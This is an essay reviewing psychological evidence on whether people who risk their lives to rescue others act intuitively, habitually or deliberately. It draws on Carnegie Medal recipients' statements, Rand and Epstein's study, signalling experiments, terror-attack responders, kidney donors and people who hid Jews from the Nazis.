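# Intuitive and deliberate decisions in heroic self-sacrifice

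## Two questions about people who risk their lives for others

Psychologists and philosophers have asked how people decide to risk or give up their lives to save someone else, partly because rescuers often say afterwards that they acted without thinking. This can mean that they decided quickly, or that the act was a trained response, which the situation triggered and which they would have made whether or not it could do any good. A quick decision need not be a trained response, so evidence that rescuers decide quickly is not enough to show that their acts are trained responses.

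On 11 August 2025, Amanda Williams, a 37-year-old delivery driver, was on her way to work in Vallejo, California, when she saw what looked like a fight between two men. According to *Latest Award Announcements* from the Carnegie Hero Fund, an American foundation that gives medals to civilian rescuers, she stopped, rolled down her window and told them she was going to call the police. One of them told her to leave. She then noticed blood on the other man's face and two steak knives in the attacker's hand. She had begun to call 911 when he raised the knives to stab again. Williams threw open the car door, ran across the street and grabbed his right wrist with both hands. He pushed her back against her car. She freed one hand, gripped the blades, twisted them away from him and immediately fled. The victim survived, and Williams had minor cuts to her hand.

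Her own words leave it unclear what went on in her mind. *Vallejo Woman Who Saved Man From Knife Attack Receives Carnegie Medal* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes her as saying that she could "either sit there and watch someone get murdered" or get out of the car and see what she could do. She names two options, which suggests that she compared them, though she may have put it that way only afterwards. She also gave a purpose for grabbing the attacker's wrist, "so he couldn't swing at him anymore". Yet she can hardly have had more than a few seconds between when the knives were raised and when she opened the car door. She may have decided then, or the decision may have been forming since she stopped the car. A separate question is whether she would still have run across the street if the attacker had dropped the knives.

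### Rescue and self-sacrifice

Williams's act was a life-risking rescue, an attempt to save another person at serious risk to one's own life. The rescuer may survive. Self-sacrifice is a narrower term for acts in which a person expects to die, or accepts death as likely, for the sake of others. The standard example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade.

People call rescuers heroes whether or not they expected to survive, and they also use the word for much less dangerous acts. For *Rare and Costly Prosocial Behaviors Are Perceived as Heroic*, Kraft-Todd and Rand (2019) asked 102 people online to name real-life acts of heroism. The edited list of 80 items included falling on a grenade and rescuing someone from a burning car, but also donating blood and admitting mistakes. The paper reports that an early consensus among researchers defines heroism more narrowly, as extraordinary action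 for the greater good with "personal risk of significant sacrifice". This definition still covers both rescuers who expect to survive and those who do not.

The two differ in what the person expects to happen, and the outcome is a poor guide to that. Jakaiden Rynearson, a 19-year-old store clerk in Peoria, Illinois, came out of her house about 15 seconds after a gunshot across the street and jogged over, calling "Hey, you OK?" The gunman stepped out from the side of the house and shot her, and she died of her wounds two and a half months later. She may well not have known he was still there. Mason Marshall came closer to self-sacrifice. In April 2026 a fire trapped him and his family on the upper floor of a duplex in Lancaster, Ohio. While neighbours were still raising a ladder, people heard him shout that he had to get the baby. He handed his five-year-old daughter out of the window to a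 police officer. When an officer urged him to climb down too, he turned back to look for his fiancée and their eight-month-old son. All three died. Even so, he may have thought he could find them and reach the window again.

That last point is the practical reason to distinguish rescue from self-sacrifice. Researchers can interview or test only rescuers who survived, and most of the people they have studied as heroes did survive.

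### The Carnegie Hero Fund

Much of the evidence about civilian rescuers concerns people honored by the Carnegie Hero Fund. Andrew Carnegie created the Fund after the Harwick mine disaster near Pittsburgh killed 181 people in January 1904, including Selwyn Taylor and Daniel Lyle, who had gone into the mine to rescue others. According to the Fund's *Historical Timeline*, Carnegie signed the deed of trust on 12 March 1904, and the Fund was officially founded on 15 April. The deed put up five million dollars in steel bonds and provided for a medal to rescuers "even if the doer be uninjured".

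The Carnegie Medal goes to civilians who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree for others in the United States and Canada. The Fund's *Award Consideration Process* sets out the current rules, which concern the rescuer's beliefs as well as the facts. The victim's life must be in imminent danger, and the rescuer must believe that it is. The rescuer must "knowingly and voluntarily" risk death or serious injury, and must perceive the risk without outside factors weakening that perception.

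The medal's rule about duty is more flexible than short descriptions suggest. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, a study of what medal recipients said in interviews, Rand and Epstein (2014) state that the rescuer must not be responsible for the victim's safety. Under the current wording, someone who is responsible, through a job or otherwise, can still qualify by going beyond the line of duty. People who rescue family members can also qualify. Marshall was trying to save his own child. Jose Villalta, a 68-year-old custodian who received the medal in the same round, died after running back into a burning house in Stockton, California, for his grandson. Erik Opal, who was 16, tackled a man who had just stabbed his father.

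The Carnegie Hero Fund receives about 800 nominations each year and awards medals for about 11 percent of them. Its staff try to gather information from the nominee, the person rescued, eyewitnesses and the agency that responded. For promising cases, an investigator interviews people by telephone and writes a detailed report. The third announcement of 2026 honoured 16 people, five of them dead, and brought the total number of medals since 1904 to 10,597. The Fund's *Year in Review* counts 69 medals in 2025, 15 of them posthumous, which is close to the long-run share of about 20 percent that the Fund reports.

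So roughly four in five medallists survived. Researchers can question or test only the survivors, such as the 27 Carnegie rescuers who took part in the personality research behind *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*. Their reports are evidence about taking a grave risk, but may not apply to people who expect to die, because a rescuer who thinks she has a fair chance of surviving may never have had to decide whether to give up her life.

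Carnegie wrote that he did not expect the Fund to create heroism, "knowing well that heroic action is impulsive". The Carnegie Hero Fund (2024) prints the remark in a leaflet on its purpose, though it is not in the deed, and the Fund's newsletter, *Impulse*, takes its name from the same idea. A rescuer can act on impulse and still meet the award rules, which require him to take the risk knowingly and voluntarily, because a person can know about a danger without stopping to weigh it. A driver who sees flames around a stranger's car knows within a second that he could burn, and he can earn the medal without having thought it over.

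### Fast and slow decisions

Carnegie's "impulsive" has a modern counterpart in psychologists' dual-process picture of the mind. Rand and Epstein describe decisions as the result of competition between two cognitive systems, one fast, automatic, intuitive and often emotional, and the other slow, controlled and deliberative. In a rescue, the fast system would produce the first impulse, and the slow system could then support or override it.

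A two-system view of the mind is compatible with two accounts of how people decide to risk their lives for others. People may leap in and consider the danger to themselves only later, or their first impulse may be to stay safe, and it takes willpower to overcome it. More time to think should make a rescue less likely on the first account and more likely on the second.

People make intuitive decisions quickly and without consciously weighing options, and deliberative decisions by consciously comparing options and their consequences. Rand and Epstein told the people who rated their interviews that intuitive decisions were fast, automatic, emotional and effortless snap judgments made without much thought, while deliberative decisions were slow, controlled, rational and effortful, with a careful weighing of options.

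These properties often occur together, but one can occur without the other. In September 2024 Luke Nelson, an insurance broker in Dallas, saw a woman stranded in her car on a flooded bridge. He called 911, gave his phone to a bystander and took off his shirt, belt, shoes and socks before he waded in. These sensible preparations took time, but they don't show whether he ever considered staying where he was. He may have decided to go as soon as he saw her, and spent the rest of the time on how to do it. He would have been slow to enter the water in either case, so the time that passes before an act is only a rough sign of how much the person weighed whether to do it.

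### Goals and habits

How quickly a person decides is a separate question from what the act depends on. A goal-directed action depends on the value of its expected outcome, and it changes when that value or the means of achieving the outcome changes. A habit is a learned response to a cue, and it persists for a time even after its outcome has lost its value.

Suppose that a commuter buys a coffee at the same station kiosk every morning. Her buying may be goal-directed, meaning that it depends on her wanting the coffee, or it may be a habit set off by the sight of the kiosk. On an ordinary day an observer can't tell which, because both lead to the same purchase. Now suppose that one morning she has already drunk two large cups at home and wants no more. Her buying was goal-directed if she walks past the kiosk, and a habit if she still joins the queue to buy. Psychologists run controlled versions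 of this test, called outcome devaluation, in the laboratory. They remove the value of the outcome and see whether the action stops. The first such morning is the most informative, because even a habit would begin to fade after a week of unwanted coffee.

A change in the means works similarly. If the kiosk moves to the other platform, a commuter who wants the coffee goes there, while one acting out of habit may walk to the old spot first.

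Habits can still be sensible. People usually form them because a response worked, and it mostly keeps working. What people loosely call a trained reflex is also a habit in the sense used here, because experience or drill has instilled the response and the person gives it without weighing it. Inborn reflexes such as blinking are different, since nobody has to learn them.

### Where the two distinctions cross

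Putting speed and purpose together gives four kinds of act. The examples are invented.

| | Depends on what the act will achieve | Follows a cue or a rule, whatever the act will achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | *Goal-directed.* A walker sees a child fall into a canal and jumps in at once. Had the child caught hold of the bank, she would have knelt and pulled him out. | *Habitual.* A retired lifeguard hears a whistle and starts running for the pool, though he knows that it is shut and empty. |
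| **Slow** | *Goal-directed.* A hiker spends ten minutes comparing ways down to an injured climber and takes the one that gives them both the best chance. | *Rule-following.* A ship's officer reads through the evacuation orders, finds that he must stay aboard to the end, and stays without asking whether anyone is left to help. |

The ship's officer is hard to place. He reads and thinks rather than acting from habit, but he is in the same column as the lifeguard because his decision to stay does not depend on whether it helps anyone. If he stayed because he believed that crews who follow their orders lose fewer passengers, he would belong in the left column with the hiker.

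The speed of an act determines its row in this table but not its column. The walker and the lifeguard might both be moving within a second, and both might truthfully say the next day that they did not think. To tell them apart, we need to know what each would have done if there had been nobody to save, or a better way to save the person. Williams gave a warning first, then reached for the phone, and used her hands only when the knives went up. She seems to have been adjusting her means to an end as the danger changed, but this is only one sequence of events, and she never faced the different circumstances that would test this interpretation.

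If rescue in an emergency is mostly habit, it should go wrong when familiar cues are misleading, and more drilling should produce more rescue attempts. If it is mostly goal-directed, people's beliefs about the victim's chances and the other available ways to help should affect what they do, even when they are in a hurry. The evidence comes from rescuers' own accounts, disaster records, personality measurements, laboratory experiments, learning theory and the philosophy of action.

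## What Carnegie Medal recipients said about their decisions

Some Carnegie Medal recipients have explained to reporters why they attempted their rescues. Rand and Epstein collected these explanations to find out whether medallists decide intuitively or deliberately. They expected the decisions to be intuitive, partly because people in several laboratory experiments had given away more money when they had to decide quickly.

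### From press interviews to ratings

Rand and Epstein listed everyone who received the medal between December 1998 and June 2012, and searched local, regional and national news sites for interviews. They copied out what each rescuer said about the decision, then cut as much as they could about the rescue itself while keeping the rest understandable. This left 51 statements, averaging 49 words. The rescuers were between 15 and 77 years old, 82 percent were men, and only two were from Canada. At its usual rate the Fund would have honoured about a thousand people in those years, so the 51 are roughly one in twenty of the recipients.

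For comparison, Rand and Epstein used texts from an earlier experiment in which people wrote about a time when either following their intuition or reasoning carefully had turned out well. They chose 25 texts of each kind, looking for those that most clearly showed intuition or careful reasoning and that resembled the rescuers' statements in length and format.

They then recruited 312 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read an explanation of intuition and deliberation, with a sample statement of each, and rated 16 randomly chosen texts on a seven-point scale from "Intuitive/Fast" (1) to "Reasoned/Slow" (7). Each text received nearly 50 ratings on average. The last row of the table comes from a separate word count.

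| | Medal recipients | Intuitive controls | Deliberative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 51 | 25 | 25 |
| Average rating | 2.61 | 2.84 | 6.23 |
| Most common rating | 1 (46.5% of ratings) | 1 (40.0%) | 7 (64.3%) |
| Texts whose average fell on the intuitive side | 92.2% | 88.0% | 0% |
| Texts with any inhibitory language | 13.5% | 8.0% | 40.0% |

Raters put the medallists' statements slightly closer to the intuitive end of the scale than the control texts written to describe an intuitive decision. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33), but the gap between the medallists' statements and the deliberative control texts was very large. Only four of the 51 statements had an average rating at the midpoint or on the deliberative side of it.

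Trimming the quotations may have made the decisions seem somewhat more intuitive. In a pilot study, 73 people rated the full quotations, and the average was 3.18, with 80 percent of statements on the intuitive side. The decisions still came across as clearly intuitive, but less so than in the trimmed versions. The pilot also included four statements that did not describe the decision, which may explain part of the difference.

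Cutting the recipients' statements is a bigger problem than these numbers suggest when the question is whether rescuers act out of habit. Rand and Epstein had a good reason to remove descriptions of the act, since they wanted raters to judge the decision. But what a rescuer did, and how she adjusted as the danger changed, is some of the best evidence that she was pursuing a goal. Amanda Williams told a reporter that she had grabbed the attacker's wrist so that he couldn't swing again. The same editing might well have removed that sentence from her statement.

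Rand and Epstein were also concerned that their raters might have misunderstood the two concepts, so they ran the texts through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words of different types. They looked only at words to do with inhibition, because most dual-process theories hold that deliberation works by restraining automatic responses. The medallists used such words significantly less often than the authors of the deliberative controls (p = 0.009) and about as often as the authors of the intuitive ones. (The percentage and the test results fit seven statements out of 52, one more than in the rating study, but this makes no difference to the conclusion.)

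This agrees with the ratings but adds little to them. Rand and Epstein chose the deliberative controls as clear examples of careful reasoning, and 60 percent of those contained no inhibitory language either. So the lack of such language in a rescuer's statement of about 50 words is weak evidence that the rescuer did not deliberate.

### Whether the rescuers had time to think

Rescuers might describe no deliberation only because they had no time to deliberate. To check this, Rand and Epstein recruited another 106 people online. Each read ten of the Fund's descriptions of the rescues and estimated how many seconds the rescuer had before it was too late to save the victim.

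The median estimate of the time available was at least 60 seconds in 36 of the 51 cases and, judging from the reported statistics, at least two minutes in 17. The statements from these less hurried rescues were still far more intuitive than the deliberative controls. Across all 51 cases, Rand and Epstein found no significant relationship between the time available and how intuitive the statement sounded (p = 0.41).

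If the estimates are roughly right, many of these rescuers had time to stop and think but, by their own account, didn't. This suggests that time pressure doesn't fully explain the lack of deliberation.

How far to trust this result depends on the estimates of how much time the rescuers had. The readers who made them worked from a summary that the Fund wrote after the event, when it was clear how the emergency had unfolded. Someone running towards a burning car does not know whether it will be engulfed in ten seconds or ten minutes. Believing she had little time would stop her from deliberating, even if she had more, but nobody asked the rescuers how much time they thought they had. Rescuers would also have needed part of the available time to reach the victim and get them out, which left less for deliberating.

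Errors in the estimates could also help explain the missing relationship. If the readers often misjudged the deadlines, a real tendency to deliberate more when there was more time would be hard to see in 51 cases. Rand and Epstein similarly note that age, gender and region did not predict the ratings, "perhaps because of a relatively small sample size".

### What the statements say

Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, was in a bakery when a man stabbed a 15-year-old girl without provocation. Kubitz immediately went for the man and ended up on his back with the knife in his ribs. He said afterwards that his only two thoughts had been "I have to get him out of the door" and "this guy could kill me, too". He added, "I think it was just instinct."

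Kubitz's first thought was to get the attacker outside, presumably because the girl would then be safe from him. His second thought shows that he knew he might die, though he may have realised this only once the struggle had begun. He does not mention considering other options, such as staying where he was or shouting for help, or asking himself whether the risk was worth taking. So his decision was probably intuitive, which may be what he meant by "instinct".

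"Instinct" can also mean a response without a purpose, but that meaning does not fit what he had just said. He said "I think", which suggests that he was guessing at an explanation rather than remembering one. He then offered two more explanations. He compared the act to his tendency to make sure that "nobody in my platoon is going to get attacked without me doing something", which sounds like a soldier's rule he had carried into civilian life. He also said that other people would do the same for his daughter, which is more like a justification.

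These explanations would have led to different behaviour if the attacker had run out of the door on his own. If Kubitz was trying to get the man away from the girl, he would have had no reason to go after him and could have attended to her wounds. If he was acting on a trained response to seeing someone attacked, he might have chased the man down the street. Kubitz probably could not have said with any confidence which he would have done.

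Two other statements that Rand and Epstein print are less complicated, but they also show how much a rater had to infer. Christine Marty, a 21-year-old student, rescued a 69-year-old from a car during a flash flood. She said she was thankful that "I was able to act and not think about it". She plainly says she did not deliberate, and she seems to have believed that thinking would have got in the way. Daryl Starnes, who was 70, climbed into a burning vehicle to rescue a woman after a crash. He said he "just did what I felt like I needed to do". His next sentence includes the words "you don't think", but he meant that he had not expected anyone to make "that big a deal out of it" afterwards. He does not say in the statement how long he took to act or whether he considered anything else.

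The raters had to place each of these on a single scale from "Intuitive/Fast" to "Reasoned/Slow". Marty is easy to place. But there is no obvious place for a rescuer who compared two ways of reaching the victim within a couple of seconds, or for one who took ten minutes to prepare without ever doubting that she would go. The scale also does not measure purpose, so the walker at the canal and the retired lifeguard could both give statements rated 1.

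David Rand has nevertheless described the results in terms of habit. In an interview for WBUR's *The Key To Being A Hero* (2015), he said that the desire to help typically comes from "a sort of an automatic conditioned response". He argued that people get into the habit of helping because small favours take little effort and usually benefit them later. In an emergency they first respond as they would in daily life, and if they stopped to think they would realise that the situation is different and that helping is a bad idea. Rand and Epstein's paper presents this explanation more cautiously as the social heuristics hypothesis, the claim that people default to the cooperative behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *The right stuff*, Rand also said that altruists are "more made than born", and suggested that upbringing, military training or religious principles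 could make a difference.

Kubitz's remark about his platoon is what one would expect if Rand is right. But the ratings would look the same if the rescuers had acted quickly because they wanted the victim to live and saw a way to make that happen. The study also has no evidence on how deliberation would have affected their decisions. Showing that deliberation discourages people from attempting a rescue would require evidence about people who stopped to think and then did not act, which a study of medal recipients cannot provide because such people do not receive medals.

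### From what rescuers say to how they decided

The lack of interviews with non-rescuers weakens the conclusion in another way. Suppose reporters had interviewed the other customers in the bakery. Some might have said they thought about helping and decided against it, and others that they froze or ran before thinking. If most gave the second answer, then people who help and people who don't would both be acting on intuition, and intuition would not explain the difference. Rand and Epstein began by asking whether people's first response is to leap in or to protect themselves. Testimony from people who leapt in can show that this was the first response for some, but not how common it is.

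The sample includes only medallists who survived long enough to give an interview, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Rescuers who died may have thought less about the danger and so prepared less well, or they may have understood better than anyone that they were unlikely to survive. Rand and Epstein also mention that some medallists may be more willing than others to give interviews, and that the press chooses what to publish. A reporter with room for one quotation may well prefer "I didn't think, I just did it" to a long, detailed account of the rescue.

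Rand and Epstein note that the emotional intensity of these events may also bias how rescuers remember them. By the time a reporter calls, a rescuer has probably told the story to the police and her family. Her account may have become shorter and simpler than what happened, and could easily leave out a few seconds of hesitation.

A more basic difficulty is that people may not be able to observe their own decisions. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, and that when asked to explain a choice, they often give the explanation that seems most plausible to them. If they are right, a rescuer with a perfect memory could still be wrong about why she acted. Kubitz, who gave three explanations in a row, seems to have been searching for a plausible one.

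These accounts can be wrong in either direction. A rescuer who never weighed anything may later supply sensible reasons because a reporter asked for them, while one who very quickly considered several things may not remember doing so and conclude that she must have acted on instinct. So when a medallist says that she didn't think, this is fairly good evidence that she doesn't remember a conscious debate with herself, but much weaker evidence about what her action depended on.

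Rand and Epstein acknowledge that they assumed intuitive-sounding statements came from intuitive decisions, and that "there may well be a disconnect" between the two. They call for neurobiological research and direct interviews with rescuers. Interviews would at least let researchers ask follow-up questions, such as what the rescuer would have done if someone else had got there first.

### Modesty and the credit for not thinking

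Rescuers may also leave their thinking out of their accounts for social reasons, such as modesty. *Heroes tend to downplay their actions* (Ellwood, 2020) reports three experiments by Nadav Klein comparing how people who perform heroic acts and people who observe them view those acts.

In one of them, 251 people each read one of 42 real news reports that described a heroic act and quoted the rescuer. The readers generally thought the rescuers underrated how heroic, admirable and extraordinary they had been. Klein then asked 240 people to write about a heroic act they had performed or witnessed. Those who wrote about their own act rated it less positively, and as less of a burden, than those who wrote about someone else's. Finally, 296 people watched a video of a real rescue, and some imagined being the rescuer. Those who did also gave the act less credit and thought it less burdensome than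 those who simply watched.

The results from the video are useful because the viewers had no real deed to be modest about. Klein's explanation, in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, is that people who help attend to different things from people who watch. He says helpers think less about what they might lose by acting and more about the good they could do for someone else. If this is also true of medallists, "I didn't think" may often mean "I didn't think about myself". A rescuer could say it honestly after concentrating hard on the victim and how to reach them. It would then be evidence that the rescuer didn't deliberate about whether to go, but we would expect to hear it from someone pursuing a goal.

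However, Klein measured credit and burden and did not ask how people had decided. The acts his participants remembered were also probably much milder than fighting a man armed with a knife. His experiments make it plausible that medallists understate their risk and courage, but concluding that they also understate how much they thought before acting requires a further assumption.

The other social reason, almost the opposite of modesty, is that people may think better of someone who helps without hesitating. *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought* gives the example of asking a colleague to lend you some cardboard boxes. If she agrees only after an awkward pause, you feel slightly differently about her, even though you get the boxes.

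Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, tested this with a story about two men, Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin "was able to decide quickly" what to do, while Nate decided only after long and careful deliberation. Some of the 119 participants read that both men handed the wallet in, and the rest read that both kept the money. Participants thought Justin had better character than Nate when both handed the wallet in, and worse character when both kept the money. They took his speed as a sign of certainty, rating his certainty at 6.17 out of 7 and Nate's at 2.33. When Critcher and colleagues controlled for this difference, the difference in moral judgment disappeared. They also checked whether participants saw the quick decision as rash, and found that participants thought Justin was less impulsive than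 Nate.

In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects his interest in the boy is unsavoury. She either accepts or refuses, after either three seconds or three days. Students condemned her more for accepting quickly than slowly. When she refused, they gave her only slightly more credit for doing it quickly, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). So the evidence that people admire a quick good decision comes mainly from the wallet story, where participants compared a fast man and a slow man side by side and the wording made Nate's slowness sound like a struggle.

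People who want to look trustworthy might therefore avoid being seen to calculate. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, including Rand, tested this idea in two experiments with economic games in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when other people could observe how they decided. Observers placed more trust in people who cooperated without calculating, and those people were in fact more trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues suggest that this could help explain extreme altruism.

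Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, later tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 published experiments, including one from Jordan and colleagues' paper. The original result came from 735 participants, and the replication, with 1,826, did not reproduce it. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as failed. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that such a failure applies to the result they tested and not necessarily to the rest of a paper.

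Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, had more success with part of it. They fixed their design and analysis before collecting data, and recruited 1,306 pairs of players for the experiment on helping. One player in each pair had ten pence and learned that another person had just lost all their money to a cheat. The player could help this victim at a cost of between zero and ten pence, and could check the exact cost before deciding. The player's partner then chose how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled this sum, and the player decided how much to give back.

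When partners would not learn whether players had checked the cost of helping, 78 percent of players checked it, compared with 69 percent when partners would learn. So being observed made some people less calculating. Players who helped without checking also returned more of the money their partners had entrusted to them, 49 percent against 44 percent. The evidence that partners rewarded them was mixed. Partners sent 63 percent of their money to helpers who had not checked and 61 percent to helpers who had. This difference was not significant by the standard test, although a Bayesian analysis favoured a real effect. Among partners who had understood the game well, the gap was wider, 68 percent against 63 percent, and significant.

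A game played for ten pence is very different from a rescue from a burning car, but if something similar happens in rescues, it could affect what medallists say in two ways. The players in these games could not lie about whether they had checked the cost, so those who wanted to seem uncalculating had to decide without checking. A rescuer with bystanders around her might do the same, and then her report of not thinking would be true. A rescuer who talks to a reporter a week later can seem uncalculating just by leaving the calculation out. The experiments support the first possibility better than the second, because none of them tested how people describe a decision afterwards. Klein, however, according to Ellwood, thinks that heroes' refusal of praise suggests reputation may not be a key incentive for extreme acts of help. In either case, "I didn't think" is convenient to say, since it sounds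 modest and also reflects well on the speaker.

Engeler and Raihani also ran a version of the helping game in which players knew the cost of helping but not the benefit, which they could choose to check. Around four in five checked. Partners sent almost as much to helpers who had checked (62 percent) as to those who had not (63 percent). When the analysis included only players who had understood the game well, it was unclear whether being observed discouraged checking. A rescuer who wants to look good may therefore have a reason to play down any thought about her own safety, but the experiment suggests she has little reason to hide that she wondered whether she could save the victim.

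## Other rescuers' accounts, including decisions that took time

A newspaper quotation of about 50 words has little room to describe what a rescuer considered on the way to the victim. Longer interviews and memoirs have more room, and some come from people who had hours, months or years to change their minds.

### Fishmongers' Hall

On 29 November 2019, Usman Khan began stabbing people at a conference on prison education in Fishmongers' Hall, beside London Bridge. He killed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones. A few people there fought him with whatever they could find, and police shot him dead on the bridge about 15 minutes after he started. Karcher (2024), in *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, compared the testimony of two of the men who fought him. She interviewed Darryn Frost, who worked in communications at the Ministry of Justice, in 2020 and 2023. She drew Steven Gallant's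 testimony from his 2023 memoir. At the time of the attack, Gallant was serving a life sentence for murder and had permission to attend for the day.

Frost looked over a banister and saw Jones falling. He had not seen Khan, but he "just knew it was going to be horrible" downstairs. He had filmed the staircase earlier that day, so he knew there was nothing at the bottom he could use as a weapon. He took a narwhal tusk off a wall in another part of the building and came back with it. When he saw that Gallant was unarmed, he gave him the tusk and ran to get a second one.

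As Karcher notes, Frost's account leaves open whether he consciously chose to find out what was happening. It is much clearer that he chose how to intervene. He remembered the layout, concluded that he would need a weapon from somewhere else, and fetched it, all within a few minutes at most. Later, when Khan was defenceless, the two men stopped other people from hitting and kicking him. If they had been fighting out of habit, we might expect them to have carried on after it stopped being useful.

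Yet Frost also described something close to a trained response. As a boy in South Africa he had seen the violence of apartheid and bullying at school, and he taught himself to "override" his "fear factor when someone else is in need". This training would have made him quicker to go downstairs, but it could not have helped him find a tusk. So habit may have had more to do with his decision to go than with how he then acted, which may have been more purposeful. He admitted that overriding his fear had sometimes got him into trouble, which suggests that he may also do it when stepping in is a bad idea.

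Gallant wrote in his memoir that "instinct took over". He had said something similar in June 2021, when a parole board asked him what his attack on Khan had in common with the killing he was in prison for. He attributed the killing to distorted thinking and "an unhealthy belief about violence", and described his actions at London Bridge as "more instinctive and selfless". He was seeking release, so he had an obvious reason to say this. He also had more to lose than most rescuers, because he disobeyed the prison officer escorting him, who had told him to stay put, and Frost thought this could have affected his sentence. Gallant says that he had renounced violence years before and broke that resolution only because he felt compelled to protect others. A much older habit of fighting may have helped him once he had begun.

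### Ambulance crews, police and doctors

*Reducing the therapeutic vacuum* (Stephens, Dave and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 26 of the 32 people invited, all of whom had been in the danger zone of five British terror attacks between 2005 and 2019, including the one at Fishmongers' Hall. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. Fifteen interviewees were police officers, paramedics, firefighters or doctors, one was a security officer, and ten were members of the public or relatives of victims. The researchers mainly wanted to know why medical care reaches the injured so late, but many interviewees also described how they came to enter the danger zone or stay in it.

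An unarmed police officer at the 2017 London Bridge attack recalled hearing screaming and said, "naturally—as you do as a copper—sort of run towards that". Running towards the screaming sounds like a habit of the job, and the officer seems to have thought so too.

A paramedic at the same attack phoned their father before going further in. The paramedic told Stephens and colleagues that the common-sense choice was to get out. But police officers and members of the public were staying, and for that reason, the paramedic said, "I knew I couldn't". Other people's decision to stay seems to have settled the matter. Rescuers who decide in an instant often say that they had no choice, and this case shows that people can say much the same after hesitating between two options.

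A doctor who went to Fishmongers' Hall hesitated briefly when armed officers asked for help inside, and one of the officers swore. The doctor's general approach was to keep "moving forward until I decide it's not safe". People who work this way make a series of small decisions, each with a little more information than the last, and can turn back at any point.

Stephens and colleagues did not count how many of their interviewees ran in and how many deliberated. All of them had been in the danger zone, and those who discussed the decision to be there agreed that it had been right. None of them had been physically harmed as a result. Someone who weighed the risk and stayed outside, or who went in and lost a colleague, might have described the decision differently.

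### Kidney donors

A person who gives a kidney to a relative usually has months to think about it, and the danger is far smaller than in a knife attack. *Exploring Knowledge About Dialysis, Transplantation, and Living Donation Among Patients* puts the death rate among donors at 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,300. In *Re-evaluating Donor Criteria*, Lantos and Siegler cite an older estimate of one in 1,600. Donors are therefore poor evidence about how people face a serious chance of death, but they do show whether people deliberate when they have time.

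The psychiatrists Carl Fellner and John Marshall interviewed some early kidney donors in the 1960s. Their first report, in 1968, covered twelve people. In the second, *Kidney Donors* (1970), they argued that informed consent was a myth in these cases. The American Medical Association's guidelines called for a reasoned, unemotional decision by someone who had heard the medical facts. Fellner and Marshall found that many donors had decided as soon as they learned that a relative needed a kidney, before doctors had explained the operation. They concluded that only the medical team was paying attention to the guidelines.

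Later research has mostly found the same. Dew, Switzer and colleagues (2005) reviewed this research in *Psychosocial Aspects of Living Organ Donation* and found that the data "overwhelmingly" supported the view that donors decide instantly. The largest recent dataset comes from Suwelack, Kröncke and colleagues (2026), in *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation*, who collected questionnaires from donors at 32 German transplant centres between 2020 and 2025. Of the 1,234 who answered the question, 1,032 (84 percent) said they had known immediately that they would donate, and 202 (16 percent) said they had to think about it first. When asked how difficult the decision had been, 475 (38 percent) chose the answer that it "wasn't a decision at all" because they had offered spontaneously. Only about 90 found it even a little difficult.

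These donors had plenty of time for second thoughts. For 71 percent of them, the medical tests and preparation took more than six months, and nearly half complained that this was too long. Half of the donors filled in the questionnaire no more than a day before they were due to donate, when it may be hard to admit ever having had doubts. But the hospitals could not see the answers, which should have made it easier to be honest.

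Donors who said they decided "immediately" may also have thought about donating before they were asked. Four in five of the German donors were giving to a partner or a child, and almost half had already been helping to care for the patient. Kidney disease often gets worse over years, so a woman who has watched her husband's kidneys fail may have considered the question many times and know her answer as soon as a doctor asks. How long her decision took would depend on whether we measured from the diagnosis or from the doctor's question.

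*Donors and Recipients of Living Kidney Donation*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that the process usually starts with "a deliberation phase", typically before the donor decides to be tested. The review describes this as a phase in which donors "begin having thoughts" about giving a kidney, which is less than comparing options. A person could have such thoughts for weeks without seriously considering saying no, so the review does not necessarily contradict the German figures.

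The speed of donors' decisions is harder to interpret. Dew and colleagues distinguish "rational" decisions, in which people gather information and evaluate alternatives, from "moral" ones, in which people accept responsibility and act on a norm without weighing costs and benefits. They suggest that a swift decision may indicate the moral kind. But a donor could also decide swiftly because she wants her brother to live and sees that her kidney would help. In an early study they cite, 83 percent of donors related to the patient said their main reason was to help save the patient's life. Many also had other motives, and 43 percent mentioned giving in to family pressure. Newswise's *Transplantation Looks at the Living Donor* reports that Swedish donors all concluded that donating was "the only option" to help their relative, which is a judgement about how to achieve a goal, however fast they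 reached it.

### People who hid Jews from the Nazis

Non-Jews who sheltered Jews in occupied Europe faced much greater danger, and in some countries the penalty was death for the whole household. The sociologist Samuel Oliner and his wife Pearl Oliner published the best-known study of these rescuers, *The Altruistic Personality*, in 1988. According to Kirkus Reviews, their sample consisted of 406 rescuers, 150 rescued survivors, and 126 people who had done little or nothing to help. More than 70 percent of the rescuers said they had taken only minutes to make their first decision to help, and 80 percent said they had consulted nobody.

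Many rescuers first helped because someone asked them to, and they may have had only minutes to answer, as when a family stood at the door at night. In this way, the first decision resembles an emergency rescue more than kidney donation. But a rescuer who agreed to shelter a family for one night had to decide in the morning whether to agree to another, and could usually have sent the family away. Yad Vashem's *Lesson Objectives and Educational Emphasis*, a guide for teachers from Israel's Holocaust memorial, describes a process that for many began "with a decision reached in an instant" and became a lasting obligation with long-term dangers.

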